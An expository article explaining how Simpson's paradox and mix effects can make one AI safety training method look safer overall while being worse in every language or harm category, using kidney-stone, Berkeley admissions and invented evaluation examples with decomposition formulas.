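# Simpson reversals in AI safety comparisons: when the method that looks safer overall is worse in every category

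## What a safety score averages over

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison that holds for a whole population reverses or disappears within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In the early data, a higher share of confirmed cases ended in death in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China. The same thing can happen when researchers compare the safety of two AI models or training methods. One can produce fewer unsafe answers overall but more in every language or category of harm, if researchers test the two on different mixes of prompts.

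### From prompts to a number

To test a language model's safety, evaluators send it a set of texts called prompts. Many are requests that the model should refuse, such as a request for instructions for making a nerve agent or for help tracking a former partner. Some place the request inside a story or a false pretext to try to get around the model's training. A judge then decides whether each answer counts as unsafe. The judge may be a person following written guidelines or a program, often a second language model with the guidelines in its prompt. The unsafe-response rate is the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of prompts, so lower is better. A model that gives 46 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts has a rate of 4.6%.

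Choices at each of these steps can change the score. Most models pick their words partly at random, so evaluators may send the same prompt several times and count every answer. When the model works through a long task with tools, evaluators count each run rather than each answer. Judges make mistakes, and a judge that reads English better than Bengali may overlook unsafe answers in Bengali. Even with a perfect judge, the score would still depend on which prompts the evaluators chose.

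The 4.6% figure depends on the prompts as well as the model, and the same model would do worse on a harder set. Evaluators usually want the score to estimate some quantity outside the test, such as the share of answers to the public that will be unsafe after release. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Two people who disagree about a pair of safety scores may well have different estimands in mind without realizing it.

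### Slices and the evaluation mix

A slice is a group of prompts that share a label, such as a language or a category of harm. For the arithmetic to work, the slices must not overlap and must together cover the whole set. A prompt about poisoning a reservoir could belong under chemical weapons or terrorism, so the evaluators have to choose one to avoid counting it twice. Most labels, such as the prompt's language, are fixed before any model sees the prompt. Others depend on what the model did, such as whether it said it was probably being tested.

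The evaluation mix is the share of the set that falls in each slice. Consider an invented set of 1,000 prompts, 800 in English and 200 in Swahili. A model gives 16 unsafe answers in English, a slice rate of 2%, and 30 in Swahili, a slice rate of 15%. Its overall rate is each slice's share times that slice's rate, added up:

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 15% = 1.6% + 3.0% = 4.6%

The general rule has the same form. Write *N* for the number of prompts in the set, *n*ₛ for the number in slice *s*, and *u*ₛ for the number of unsafe answers in that slice. Then

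overall rate = Σₛ (*n*ₛ / *N*) × (*u*ₛ / *n*ₛ)

where the first factor is the slice's share of the mix and the second is its slice rate. The *n*ₛ cancels, which leaves the total of unsafe answers divided by the total of prompts. The rule is therefore an identity and holds for any model and any set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it in terms of conditional probabilities, where it goes by the name of the law of total probability.

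Suppose the evaluators rebuild the set with 500 prompts in each language, and the model's rate in each language stays the same. The overall rate becomes 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 15%, or 8.5%. The score has nearly doubled although the model has not changed, and an observer who saw only the two overall rates might conclude that the model had become less safe.

An evaluator who kept the original 1,000 prompts but took the plain average of the two slice rates would also get 8.5%, because a plain average gives every slice equal weight regardless of size. *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (Fenton, Neil and Constantinou, 2015) uses two imaginary students on a ten-module course to show that the choice of average can change who ranks higher. Fred averages 50 in his first year and 70 in his second. Jane trails him in both years, with 40 and 62, and the plain average of the two years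 puts Fred ahead by 60 to 51. But Fred took seven of his modules in the first year, when both students scored lower, and Jane took eight of hers in the second, so Jane is ahead over all ten modules, by 57.6 to 56.0. Fenton and colleagues regard the average of averages as a mistake. That is a little strong, since an evaluator may have good reasons for giving every language equal weight, but readers of a table of safety scores need to know which kind of average it contains.

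### The kidney-stone study

The best-known real case comes from surgery. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, followed 1,052 patients with kidney stones. Surgeons treated 350 by open surgery (treatment A) and 350 by percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), which reaches the stone through a small puncture in the skin. The remaining patients had shock-wave treatment, alone or combined with the puncture operation. A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Treatment A succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and treatment B in 289 (83%). Treatment B also cost the health service roughly half as much per patient.

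In *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) separate the study's figures for small stones from those for large ones, and the order changes. These are success rates, so here higher is better.

| | Treatment A (open surgery) | Treatment B (puncture operation) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
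| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| Small stones as a share of all cases | 25% | 77% |

Treatment A had 81 successes on small stones and 192 on large ones, for a total of 273. Treatment B had 234 and 55, for a total of 289. Each treatment had 350 patients. Treatment A's success rate is about six percentage points higher than Treatment B's on small stones and about four points higher on large ones, but almost five points lower when the two sizes are combined.

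The identity from the Swahili example accounts for this. Treatment A's overall rate is 0.2486 × 93.1% + 0.7514 × 73.0% = 78.0%, and treatment B's is 0.7714 × 86.7% + 0.2286 × 68.8% = 82.6%. Three quarters of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Nickerson and Brown combine the two operations and find success rates of 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones. That 16-point gap is more than three times the gap between the two operations' overall rates. Treatment B leads overall because most of its cases were easier. A difference in mix does not always cause a reversal, and whether it does depends on how far apart the slice rates are.

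The example applies to AI safety if we count failures instead of successes, so that lower is better. Treatment B fails in 17% of all cases and treatment A in 22%, but B fails more often on both small stones (13% against 7%) and large stones (31% against 27%). If a failure is an unsafe answer and stone size is language, treatment B is a training method with the better overall rate and the worse rate in every language. This is a full reversal, or Simpson's paradox in the strict sense. In the more common situation, masking, a good overall rate hides a bad result in some slices but not in all.

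Medical statisticians usually discuss the kidney-stone study as an example of confounding. Julious and Mullee (1994) did so in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, published in the *British Medical Journal* eight years after the study appeared there. Their definition, as quoted in a letter by Charig (1995), is that confounding arises when a third variable is strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome. Simpson's paradox is an extreme case, in which the third variable reverses the effect first seen. In the kidney-stone data, the exposure is the operation and the third variable is the size of the stone. In a safety evaluation, the exposure is the training method and the third variable might be the language of the prompt.

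The pattern is older than its name. In 1899 Karl Pearson and two colleagues reported on the length and breadth of human skulls. According to the web article *Simpson paradox*, the correlation between the two measurements was close to zero among men (0.087) and among women (−0.042), but rose to 0.197 when Pearson pooled the sexes. In 1903 Udny Yule described how an association can appear in a whole population although none exists in its parts. The first reversal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions is a student exercise in Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 logic textbook. Edward Simpson's paper followed in 1951, but its medical example doesn't contain a reversal either. Among his 52 imaginary patients, half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. Yet treated men did better than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women did better than untreated women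 (44% against 40%). Nickerson and Brown call this the weak form of the paradox and reserve "strong form" for a true reversal, which is what most later writers have meant by the paradox. Colin Blyth introduced the name in 1972, according to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025).

### How two safety methods come to face different mixes

Two methods face the same mix of prompts when evaluators send both the same set and count every answer. Many comparisons instead combine scores from separate tests. In the simplest case, a reader takes one method's rate from a paper that used English prompts and a rival's from a paper that used prompts in ten languages. A single test set can cause the same problem if it changes over time. Its maintainers may drop prompts that every recent model refuses and add harder ones, while last year's model was scored on the old version.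 Red-teamers, whom developers engage to provoke unsafe answers, often choose their own targets and tend to go where their first attempts succeed, so each model faces a different collection of attacks. A model with a reputation for being robust may attract the most determined attacks, and its total, like that of open surgery, then consists mostly of hard cases. The mix can also differ in live traffic, the conversations of real users after release. One product may be used mainly by programmers and another by teenagers, and users also adapt to the model they are using. Someone who is refused may rephrase the request, switch to another language or take it to a competitor, and the mix then depends partly on the safety method being tested.

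There are four positions on which comparison to trust when the mixes differ. One is to compare slice by slice and call a method safer if it has the lower rate in every language or category, because each user request belongs to one of them. Another is to choose a single target mix, such as the one a developer expects after release, and use it to weight both methods' slice rates, which gives each method a standardized rate. A third is to trust the overall rate, on the grounds that dividing the prompts can mislead, especially where the slices depend on how the model behaved or where the method has changed the mix. The most demanding position is that scores from different prompts cannot rank two methods, and that both methods should answer the same prompts before anyone compares them.

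## How a full reversal arises, and how it differs from masking

All four positions rest on the same arithmetic, and an invented example with two languages is enough to show it.

### Two methods and two languages

Suppose two teams train the same base model to refuse harmful requests, one with method A and the other with method B. Each team tests its model on its own set of 1,000 prompts. Method A's prompts are mostly in English, and method B's are mostly in Swahili. All the figures are invented.

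| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 unsafe of 900 (3%) | 6 unsafe of 300 (2%) |
| Swahili | 30 unsafe of 100 (30%) | 140 unsafe of 700 (20%) |
| All prompts | 57 unsafe of 1,000 (5.7%) | 146 unsafe of 1,000 (14.6%) |
| Swahili share of the set | 10% | 70% |

This is a full reversal because A gives unsafe answers more often than B in both English and Swahili, even though its overall rate is less than half of B's. Anyone who saw only the overall rates would choose A, but English-speaking and Swahili-speaking users would both be safer with B.

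A full reversal is possible because an overall rate is a weighted average, and the two methods have different weights. It looks impossible because we expect larger parts to make a larger whole, which Wijayatunga (2018), in *Viewing Simpson's Paradox*, points out is true of sums. A's two slice rates add up to 33 and B's to 22, whatever the choice of prompts. In the overall rates, however, A's English rate counts nine times as much as its Swahili rate, while B's Swahili rate counts more than twice as much as its English rate. A's overall rate is therefore close to 3% and B's is close to 20%, so the overall comparison is in effect between A in English and B in Swahili.

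The two-language example treats its rates as exact, but rates calculated from real counts have random error. The English gap of one point has a standard error (the typical size of the random error in a difference) of about one point, so chance alone could easily produce it. The Swahili gap of ten points is about twice its standard error. Percus and Percus (2018) note in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox* that a reversal in the raw rates may not be statistically significant. To show that a method is worse in every slice, an evaluator needs enough prompts in each one.

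### Splitting the gap into a slice part and a mix part

A's overall rate is 8.9 points lower than B's. The gap reflects differences in both the methods and the prompts. If B had faced A's mix of prompts and kept its rate in each language, its overall rate would have been 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. Going from B's actual 14.6% to 3.8% changes only the mix, and going from 3.8% to A's 5.7% changes only the rates within each language.

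mix part = 3.8 − 14.6 = −10.8 points

slice part = 5.7 − 3.8 = +1.9 points

The slice part is positive, so A is less safe on this mix by 1.9 points. The easier mix gives A a 10.8-point advantage, which more than cancels that deficit, and the two parts add up to −8.9.

For the general formula, write *a*ₛ and *b*ₛ for the two methods' rates in slice *s*, and *p*ₛ and *q*ₛ for that slice's share of A's set and of B's. Adding and subtracting Σₛ *p*ₛ*b*ₛ, which is B's score on A's mix, gives

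gap = Σₛ *p*ₛ(*a*ₛ − *b*ₛ) + Σₛ (*p*ₛ − *q*ₛ)*b*ₛ

where the first sum is the slice part and the second is the mix part.

The calculation could equally use A's score on B's mix, which is 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 30% = 21.9%. The slice part is then +7.3 and the mix part −16.2. Both are larger in magnitude than before, but the total is still −8.9. A trails B by ten points in Swahili and only one in English, so a mix with more Swahili increases A's disadvantage.

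Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way around this choice in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe the problem she was working on: how much of the difference between two populations' death rates is attributable to differences in their age, sex or race composition. Her formula uses averages of the two populations throughout. It weights each slice gap by the mean of the two shares, and each difference in share by the mean of the two rates:

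gap = Σₛ ½(*p*ₛ + *q*ₛ)(*a*ₛ − *b*ₛ) + Σₛ (*p*ₛ − *q*ₛ) × ½(*a*ₛ + *b*ₛ)

In the example, the averaged shares are 60% English and 40% Swahili, and the averaged rates are 2.5% and 25%.

slice part = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = +4.6 points

mix part = 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 25 = −13.5 points

These figures are halfway between the results of the two one-sided calculations, and their size is the same whichever method the evaluator starts from. Kitagawa also worked out a three-component version. With B as the baseline, A's higher slice rates contribute +7.3 on B's mix, A's easier mix contributes −10.8 at B's rates, and the remaining −5.4 is an interaction. It is negative because A has few prompts in the language where it trails most. The averaged formula splits the interaction equally between the slice part and the mix part.

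The split requires only the slice rates and the shares. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that it doesn't need individual records, so an outsider can do it for any evaluation that publishes both sets of figures. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021*, which applies the formula to births, describes the composition part as the difference that would remain if each group had the same rate in both populations and only the group sizes differed. Similarly, if two methods both scored 2.5% in English and 25% in Swahili, their overall rates would be 4.75% on A's mix and 18.25% on B's, a difference of 13.5 points.

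Reporting the two parts in points, each with its sign, is clearer than expressing them as percentages of the gap, which can mislead when the parts have opposite signs. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, includes a correction of this error. Mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Changes within birthweight bands contributed −8.01, and a less favourable distribution of birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier attributed about 95% of the improvement to changes within the bands, but withdrew that figure because it ignored the signs of the two parts. In the two-language example, the mix part would be about 152% of the gap and the slice part −52%.

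### When a reversal cannot happen

No full reversal is possible if both methods' slice rates are averaged with the same weights. Call the common weights *w*ₛ. They are positive and add up to 1. Then

Σₛ *w*ₛ*a*ₛ − Σₛ *w*ₛ*b*ₛ = Σₛ *w*ₛ(*a*ₛ − *b*ₛ)

If A is worse in every slice, each term on the right is positive, so the total is positive and A is worse on average too. The right-hand side is an average of the slice gaps, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In the example, A has the worse standardized rate on any target mix, by one to ten points depending on the mix.

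*Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility (2014)* traces this observation to Colin Blyth's 1972 paper, which stated it in terms of probability. Both methods have the same weights when method and slice are independent, meaning that knowing which method received a prompt doesn't help you guess its language.

A reversal requires a difference in mix, but that difference alone is not enough. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, looked for reversals in data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and derived a second condition, that the outcome must vary across the slices. If B had the same rate in both languages, its overall rate would be the same on every mix, so A could not be worse in each language and still have a lower overall rate. The same holds if A's rate does not vary. The worse method's mix must also contain a larger share of the easier prompts.

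Alipourfard and colleagues studied trends, using equations that split a change in an average much as Kitagawa's formula does. In one of their examples, the average length of Reddit comments appeared to fall over time, although it rose within each group of users who had joined in the same year. Later joiners wrote shorter comments and made up a growing share of the total. A changing user base could similarly mislead a developer who tracks a monthly unsafe-response rate.

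#### Checking the ranges

Wijayatunga gives a simple test for whether a reversal is possible, using only the slice rates. A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest inputs, so A's overall rate must be between 3% and 30%, and B's between 2% and 20%. These ranges overlap, so A can come out ahead. If A's rates had been 25% in English and 30% in Swahili, its overall rate would have been at least 25%, which is above B's maximum of 20%. In general, no mix can produce a reversal if the worse method's best slice is worse than the better method's worst slice.

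If the ranges overlap, some pair of mixes would produce a reversal, since A's set could consist almost entirely of its best slice and B's of its worst. The actual mixes may not produce one. When slice rates run from near zero to 20% or more, as they do here, the ranges will usually overlap, so the test will rarely rule out a reversal.

#### Checking the size of the mix part

A tighter limit uses the shares as well. Each method's shares add up to 100%, so if A's set has more of some slices than B's, it must have equally less of others. In the example, A's set has 60 points more English and 60 points less Swahili. With any number of slices, the share that would have to move to turn one mix into the other is half the sum of the absolute differences. Moving that share can change the average by no more than the difference between the highest and the lowest slice rate, multiplied by the share that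 moves. So

size of the mix part ≤ ½ Σₛ |*p*ₛ − *q*ₛ| × (highest slice rate − lowest slice rate)

With B's slice rates, the limit is 0.6 × (20 − 2), or 10.8 points, which equals the mix part found above. The mix part always equals the limit when there are two slices. With more slices, it is often smaller, because some of the share moves between slices with similar rates.

This helps a reader who knows both mixes but has slice rates for only one method. In a full reversal, the slice part counts against the method that leads overall, so the lead must be smaller than the limit. A's lead of 8.9 points is below the limit of 10.8, which is consistent with a reversal. If the two Swahili shares had differed by only ten points, the limit with B's rates would be 1.8 points, and a lead of three points would show that A was better in at least one language.

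#### How much the mix has to change

The reversal can end well before the two sets have the same language mix. If B's set stays as it is, with an overall rate of 14.6%, and *x* is the Swahili share of A's set, then A's overall rate in per cent is 3 + 27*x*. At a Swahili share of 30%, A's rate would be 11.1%, still lower than B's. It reaches 14.6% when *x* is 11.6/27, or about 43%, and above that share B has the better rate overall as well as in each language. A 43% share is still 27 percentage points below the 70% share in B's set.

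If A's set stays fixed at 10% Swahili instead, the reversal holds whenever B's Swahili share is above about 21%. A difference of about 11 points is enough because A's disadvantage is small on a mostly English set. The difference in mix needed for a reversal therefore varies, so readers can't rely on one fixed threshold to decide when to worry.

Full reversals are uncommon in tables of random numbers. *Odds are the sign is right* (Knaeble and Chan, 2018) cites a result by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that about one in sixty tables with two groups, two slices and two outcomes shows Simpson's paradox, if every set of proportions is equally likely. This rate is weak evidence of how often reversals occur in safety evaluations, where people choose the prompts.

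### Masking on identical prompts

An invented method C answers the same 1,000 prompts as method A. It gives 9 unsafe answers to the 900 English prompts (1%) and 40 to the 100 Swahili prompts (40%). Its overall unsafe-answer rate is 4.9%, compared with 5.7% for A, so it looks slightly safer. It is safer than A by two percentage points in English but worse by ten in Swahili.

The mixes are identical, so the mix part is zero and the whole gap comes from the slice rates:

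C's rate minus A's rate = 0.9 × (1 − 3) + 0.1 × (40 − 30) = −1.8 + 1.0 = −0.8 points

Masking occurs when a small gain on many prompts outweighs a large loss on a few. It requires only that one method be better than the other in some slices and worse in others. A training method that used mostly English data could produce masking on a single, carefully controlled test set, where no full reversal could occur.

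The two problems therefore call for different precautions. B comes out ahead of A on any mix of prompts, provided both methods are tested on the same one. A and C already share a mix, and their order depends on what it is. If the Swahili share is *x*, C's rate minus A's is −2 + 12*x* points, so C has the better overall rate when less than one sixth (about 17%) of the prompts are in Swahili, and A has the better rate above that. On the mix that B faced, C's rate would be 28.3% and A's 21.9%. An evaluator who wants to rank A and C has to decide how much each language should count, and one who wants to know about Swahili speakers has to look at the Swahili rate.

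### Berkeley and the partial reversal

In an intermediate case between full reversal and masking on one mix, the mix produces the overall lead but some slices still agree with it. The most famous example of Simpson's paradox fits this case. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined the figures by department. The six largest departments show the pattern in their admission rates, where higher is better for the applicant.

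| Department | Men: applicants and share admitted | Women: applicants and share admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 825 (62%) | 108 (82%) |
| B | 560 (63%) | 25 (68%) |
| C | 325 (37%) | 593 (34%) |
| D | 417 (33%) | 375 (35%) |
| E | 191 (28%) | 393 (24%) |
| F | 373 (6%) | 341 (7%) |
| All six | 2,691 (45%) | 1,835 (30%) |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments and men in the other two. Departments A and B admitted almost two thirds of their applicants. Just over half of the men applied to one of those two, but only 7% of the women did.

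The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which follows a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, recalculates Berkeley's overall admission rates for men and women by weighting each department's rates by its share of all 4,526 applicants. The men's rate becomes 39% and the women's 43%, so the order flips. Nearly all of that four-point lead comes from department A, which received 21% of the applications and admitted women at a rate 20 points higher than men. The differences in the other five departments nearly cancel out. The women's lead also depends on the weights, and is about seven points with the men's mix of applications but close to zero with the women's. In a full reversal, every common mix gives the same order, but this isn't guaranteed for the Berkeley figures.

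Writers disagree about whether to call this Simpson's paradox. Knaeble and Dutter (2015), in *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects*, quote Clifford Wagner's strict definition, which requires a reversal in every category, and observe that Berkeley does not meet it, although Bickel and colleagues used the name. They propose the broader term "reversal" for any case in which the estimated effect of group membership changes sign once a regression takes the categories into account. Alipourfard and colleagues found that requiring the trend in every slice to oppose the overall trend was too strict for noisy data on human behaviour. Their search program therefore averages the directions of the slice trends and compares the result with the overall trend.

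The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and the statistician Palash Sarkar take the stricter view. In *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference* (2021), they list every possible outcome of a comparison with two slices. Each slice and the total can favour one side, favour the other or show a tie, which makes 27 combinations, and they prove that all 27 can occur. They count only four as the paradox. In all four, both slices favour the same side, while the total favours the other side in two cases and is a tie in the other two. They exclude every case in which the slices favour opposite sides.

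Knaeble and Chan offer evaluators a more useful distinction. They add up the slice gaps, weighting each by its slice's share of all cases, as in the Berkeley recalculation, and check whether the result has the opposite sign to the raw gap. For methods A and B, the weighted gap is +4.6 points and the raw gap is −8.9. The weighted gap equals Kitagawa's slice part because the two sets are the same size. Every full reversal passes this test, and any comparison that passes must have a reversal in at least one slice. When the gap between the methods is the same in every slice, any reversal must be a full one.

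By this test, methods C and B form a partial reversal. C's overall rate is 4.9% and B's is 14.6%. C is better in English (1% against 2%) but worse in Swahili (40% against 20%). On the combined mix of 60% English and 40% Swahili, C would score 16.6% and B 9.2%. Even on C's own mostly English mix, B would score 3.8%, better than C's 4.9%. On a common mix, C would lead only if Swahili made up less than about 5% of the prompts. A partial reversal is a kind of masking, but it differs from the comparison of C with A because C's lead over B comes from the difference in mix.

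The mix can also create an overall gap between methods that perform the same in every slice. Percus and Percus simplify the Berkeley case to two departments, one that admits 20% of applicants of either sex and one that admits 50%. If 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women apply to the department that admits 50%, and the rest apply to the other, the university admits 41% of the men and 29% of the women. The slice part is zero, so the mix accounts for all 12 points of the gap.

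The table summarizes the four cases for unsafe-response rates, where the leading method is the one with the lower overall rate.

| Case | The leading method, slice by slice | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | Worse in every slice | Different mixes, rates that vary across slices for both methods, and a mix part larger than the slice part | A against B |
| Partial reversal | Worse in some slices, and worse on the combined mix | Different mixes, and slice gaps that favour the other method on the combined mix | C against B |
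| Masking on one mix | Worse in some slices, better in others | Slice gaps in opposite directions, with no difference in mix | C against A |
| Gap from the mix alone | Equal in every slice | Different mixes, and rates that vary across slices | The simplified Berkeley departments |

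## The case for comparing slice by slice

In the two-language example, method B is safer than method A in each language, so any mixture of English and Swahili speakers is better off with B. A developer who compares slice by slice doesn't need to forecast who will use the model, and can't use a good result in one language to hide a bad result in another.

Suppose a developer used the slice rates when it knew a user's language and the overall rates when it didn't. It would give B to users whose language it knew and A to everyone else, even though they all write in English or Swahili and B is safer in both languages. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quotes the statistician Melvin Novick calling the same policy ridiculous in a medical example.

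Drug regulators have also had to decide whether to pool results. Percus and Percus describe a drug, Xinlay, that failed to beat a placebo in two separately designed trials. Its manufacturer proposed pooling the results, which would have put the drug ahead, but the regulator's panel refused.

### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage stated the general rule behind this argument in 1954. As Pearl recounts in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), Savage imagined a businessman considering buying a property who thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy now, without knowing who will win. In general, anyone who would prefer one act to another if an event occurs, and also if it does not, should prefer that act before finding out. Savage wrote that he knew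 of no other principle of decision, outside logic itself, that people accept so readily.

If the event is the user's language and the act is the choice of method, the principle favours B. But in 1972 Colin Blyth used Simpson's paradox to construct a game in which the principle fails. In a two-language version of the game, a player chooses a method, draws answers at random from the pooled records of both evaluations until one from that method turns up, and wins a dollar if that answer is safe. A player who knows the prompt's language should choose B, which gives a safe answer more often than A in both English (98% against 97%) and Swahili (80% against 70%). A player who knows nothing about the prompt should choose A, which wins 94.3% of the time against 85.4% for B. The principle fails because choosing A also makes an English prompt more likely (90% against 30% for B).

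The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a counterexample that works without numbers. In his version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks his purchase would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city. Buying the property is then a good decision after the election, whoever wins, but a terrible one before it.

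Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. Pearl considers this too restrictive, because it would exclude any study in which, say, women seek treatment more often than men. Building on work by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, he excludes only cases where the act causes the change. In his version, an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subpopulation also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the subpopulations' shares. For two methods and a slice *s*, the condition is

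P(*s* | do(A)) = P(*s* | do(B))

where do(A) means that someone puts method A into use, as opposed to finding records in which A was in use already.

Pearl's condition suits the two-language example. The test sets had different language mixes because two teams chose different prompts, not because of either method. If the developer's choice of method doesn't change which languages users write in, the mix after release would be the same for both methods, which rules out a reversal. The condition fails if the method affects who uses the product or what they ask, a possibility discussed under the case for the overall rate.

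The argument also needs slices that don't overlap, a result that Pearl credits to Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. If slices overlap, the argument can fail even when both methods answer the same prompts. Suppose two methods answer 300 prompts, of which 100 are only about weapons, 100 are only about terrorism and 100 are about both. The first method gives 10 unsafe answers, all to prompts about both topics. The second gives 6 to prompts about weapons alone and 6 to prompts about terrorism alone. If an evaluator includes the prompts about both topics in each slice, the second method has fewer unsafe answers on weapons (6 out of 200, against 10) and on terrorism, by the same margin. But it gives 12 unsafe answers in total, while the first method gives 10.

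A label must also mean the same thing in both sets. Pearl illustrates this with a joke, attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that migrants who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Doctors see the same effect when better detection moves people with mild disease from the healthy group to the sick group. Average survival rises in both groups, although nobody lives longer.

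The same thing can happen to unsafe-response rates. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 low-risk prompts and 50 of 100 high-risk prompts. Twenty of the low-risk prompts are borderline, and the model answers 6 of those unsafely. If a second team counts those 20 as high-risk, the low-risk rate falls from 10% to 5% (4 of 80) and the high-risk rate from 50% to 47% (56 of 120). The model looks safer in both slices, although its answers and its overall rate of 30% haven't changed. Two teams with different definitions could therefore produce an apparent reversal between two equally safe methods.

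### Which slices to use

A slice rate is itself an average, so the problem that arose between languages can arise again within a single language. The Swahili prompts in the two sets may have different mixes of harm categories. The table divides the answers in the two-language example by harm category, into fraud and weapons. The split is invented, but the totals for each language are the same as before.

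| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| English, fraud | 24 unsafe of 600 (4%) | 3 unsafe of 60 (5%) |
| English, weapons | 3 unsafe of 300 (1%) | 3 unsafe of 240 (1.25%) |
| Swahili, fraud | 28 unsafe of 80 (35%) | 80 unsafe of 200 (40%) |
| Swahili, weapons | 2 unsafe of 20 (10%) | 60 unsafe of 500 (12%) |

A now has the lower rate in all four slices. Both methods do worse on fraud, which makes up 80% of A's Swahili prompts but 29% of B's. Fraud also makes up a larger share of A's English prompts than of B's. A's prompts were more often in the easier language, but they were also more often about fraud, and a comparison by language alone corrects only for the difference in language. With four slices, the sure-thing argument favours A.

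Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of binary factors, there is a dataset whose conclusion reverses each time an analyst splits it by one more factor. In their worked example, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 60%. The first factor divides the cases into two groups, and treatment 1 does worse in both (20% against 35%, and 89% against 94%). With a second factor, treatment 1 does better in all four groups, and with a third, it does worse in all eight.

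The finest split is not always the right one. Pearl's 2013 article describes an imaginary study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parental income. Pearl also constructs a causal diagram with five extra variables in which every added variable reverses the comparison, and the correct answer alternates between the separate and the combined figures. An analyst can't determine where to stop splitting from the data alone and must also know how the variables affect one another.

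Repeated reversals are easier to construct than to demonstrate with real prompts. In Dai and Wang's eight-way split, the smallest group contains about 0.2% of the cases for treatment 1, which would be about two prompts in a set of 1,000. In the fraud and weapons table, all four gaps are at most 0.8 standard errors. The table shows that A could be safer within each category, but a real evaluation with these counts would be very weak evidence that it was.

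#### Splits made to order

An analyst can reverse a result without finding a suitable factor to split on. Percus and Percus show that anyone can divide a comparison into two parts so that the result in each part is the opposite of the overall result, which they call the inverse Simpson paradox. Suppose one method gives 60 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts and a rival gives 100 to a different 1,000. An analyst sorts the first method's prompts into 200 "hard" ones with 44 unsafe answers (22%) and 800 "easy" ones with 16 (2%), then sorts the rival's into 450 "hard" ones with 90 unsafe answers (20%) and 550 "easy" ones with 10 (1.8%). The rival now looks safer in both groups. This always works if the analyst can see the answers while sorting the prompts. In this example, however, the gap on hard prompts is only about 0.6 of its standard error.

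Percus and Percus suggest that a litigant could look for the split that reverses a result most strongly and then think up a description to fit the groups. Their example of two hospitals shows how plausible such a split can look. Hospital A saves 900 of 1,000 patients and hospital B saves 800 of 1,000, but B does better both with patients who arrive in good shape (98% against 97%) and with those who arrive in poor shape (53% against 30%). Patients in good shape make up 90% of A's arrivals and 60% of B's. Percus and Percus use only the hospitals' totals to calculate a reversing split, which would put 93.5% of A's patients and 73.8% of B's in the first group. That is not far from the split in the example, and they concede that the line between good and poor shape is fuzzy. A safety evaluator has similar room for choice when applying labels such as "adversarial" or "ambiguous".

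A computer can search for reversals among labels that already exist. The estimate that one random table in sixty contains a reversal applies to a single split, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the estimate's practical value because researchers can group real data in many ways. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data*, wrote a program that finds every reversal in a table of records. In one of their examples, Irish lenders approved 22% of applications for moving loans and 20% for house loans, but house loans had the higher approval rate in four of five regions and tied in the fifth. The program accepts ties, so its definition is looser than a full reversal requires.

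The preprint of that work, *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025), reports 3,880 reversals in census records, 6,878 in mushroom data, 18,330 in the loan data and 1,464,250 in a health survey of 253,681 people. The program tries each attribute as a way to split each pair of subgroups, so these counts show how easily a search can find reversals, not how often they occur in comparisons chosen beforehand.

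Many of these reversals duplicated others. If every region has its own code, a reversal by region is also a reversal by code. Yang and colleagues call such duplicates redundant, and found that they made up from 20.3% of the reversals in the census records to 47.8% in the mushroom data. If each language in a safety evaluation had its own translation agency, an evaluator should count a reversal by language and a reversal by agency as one piece of evidence.

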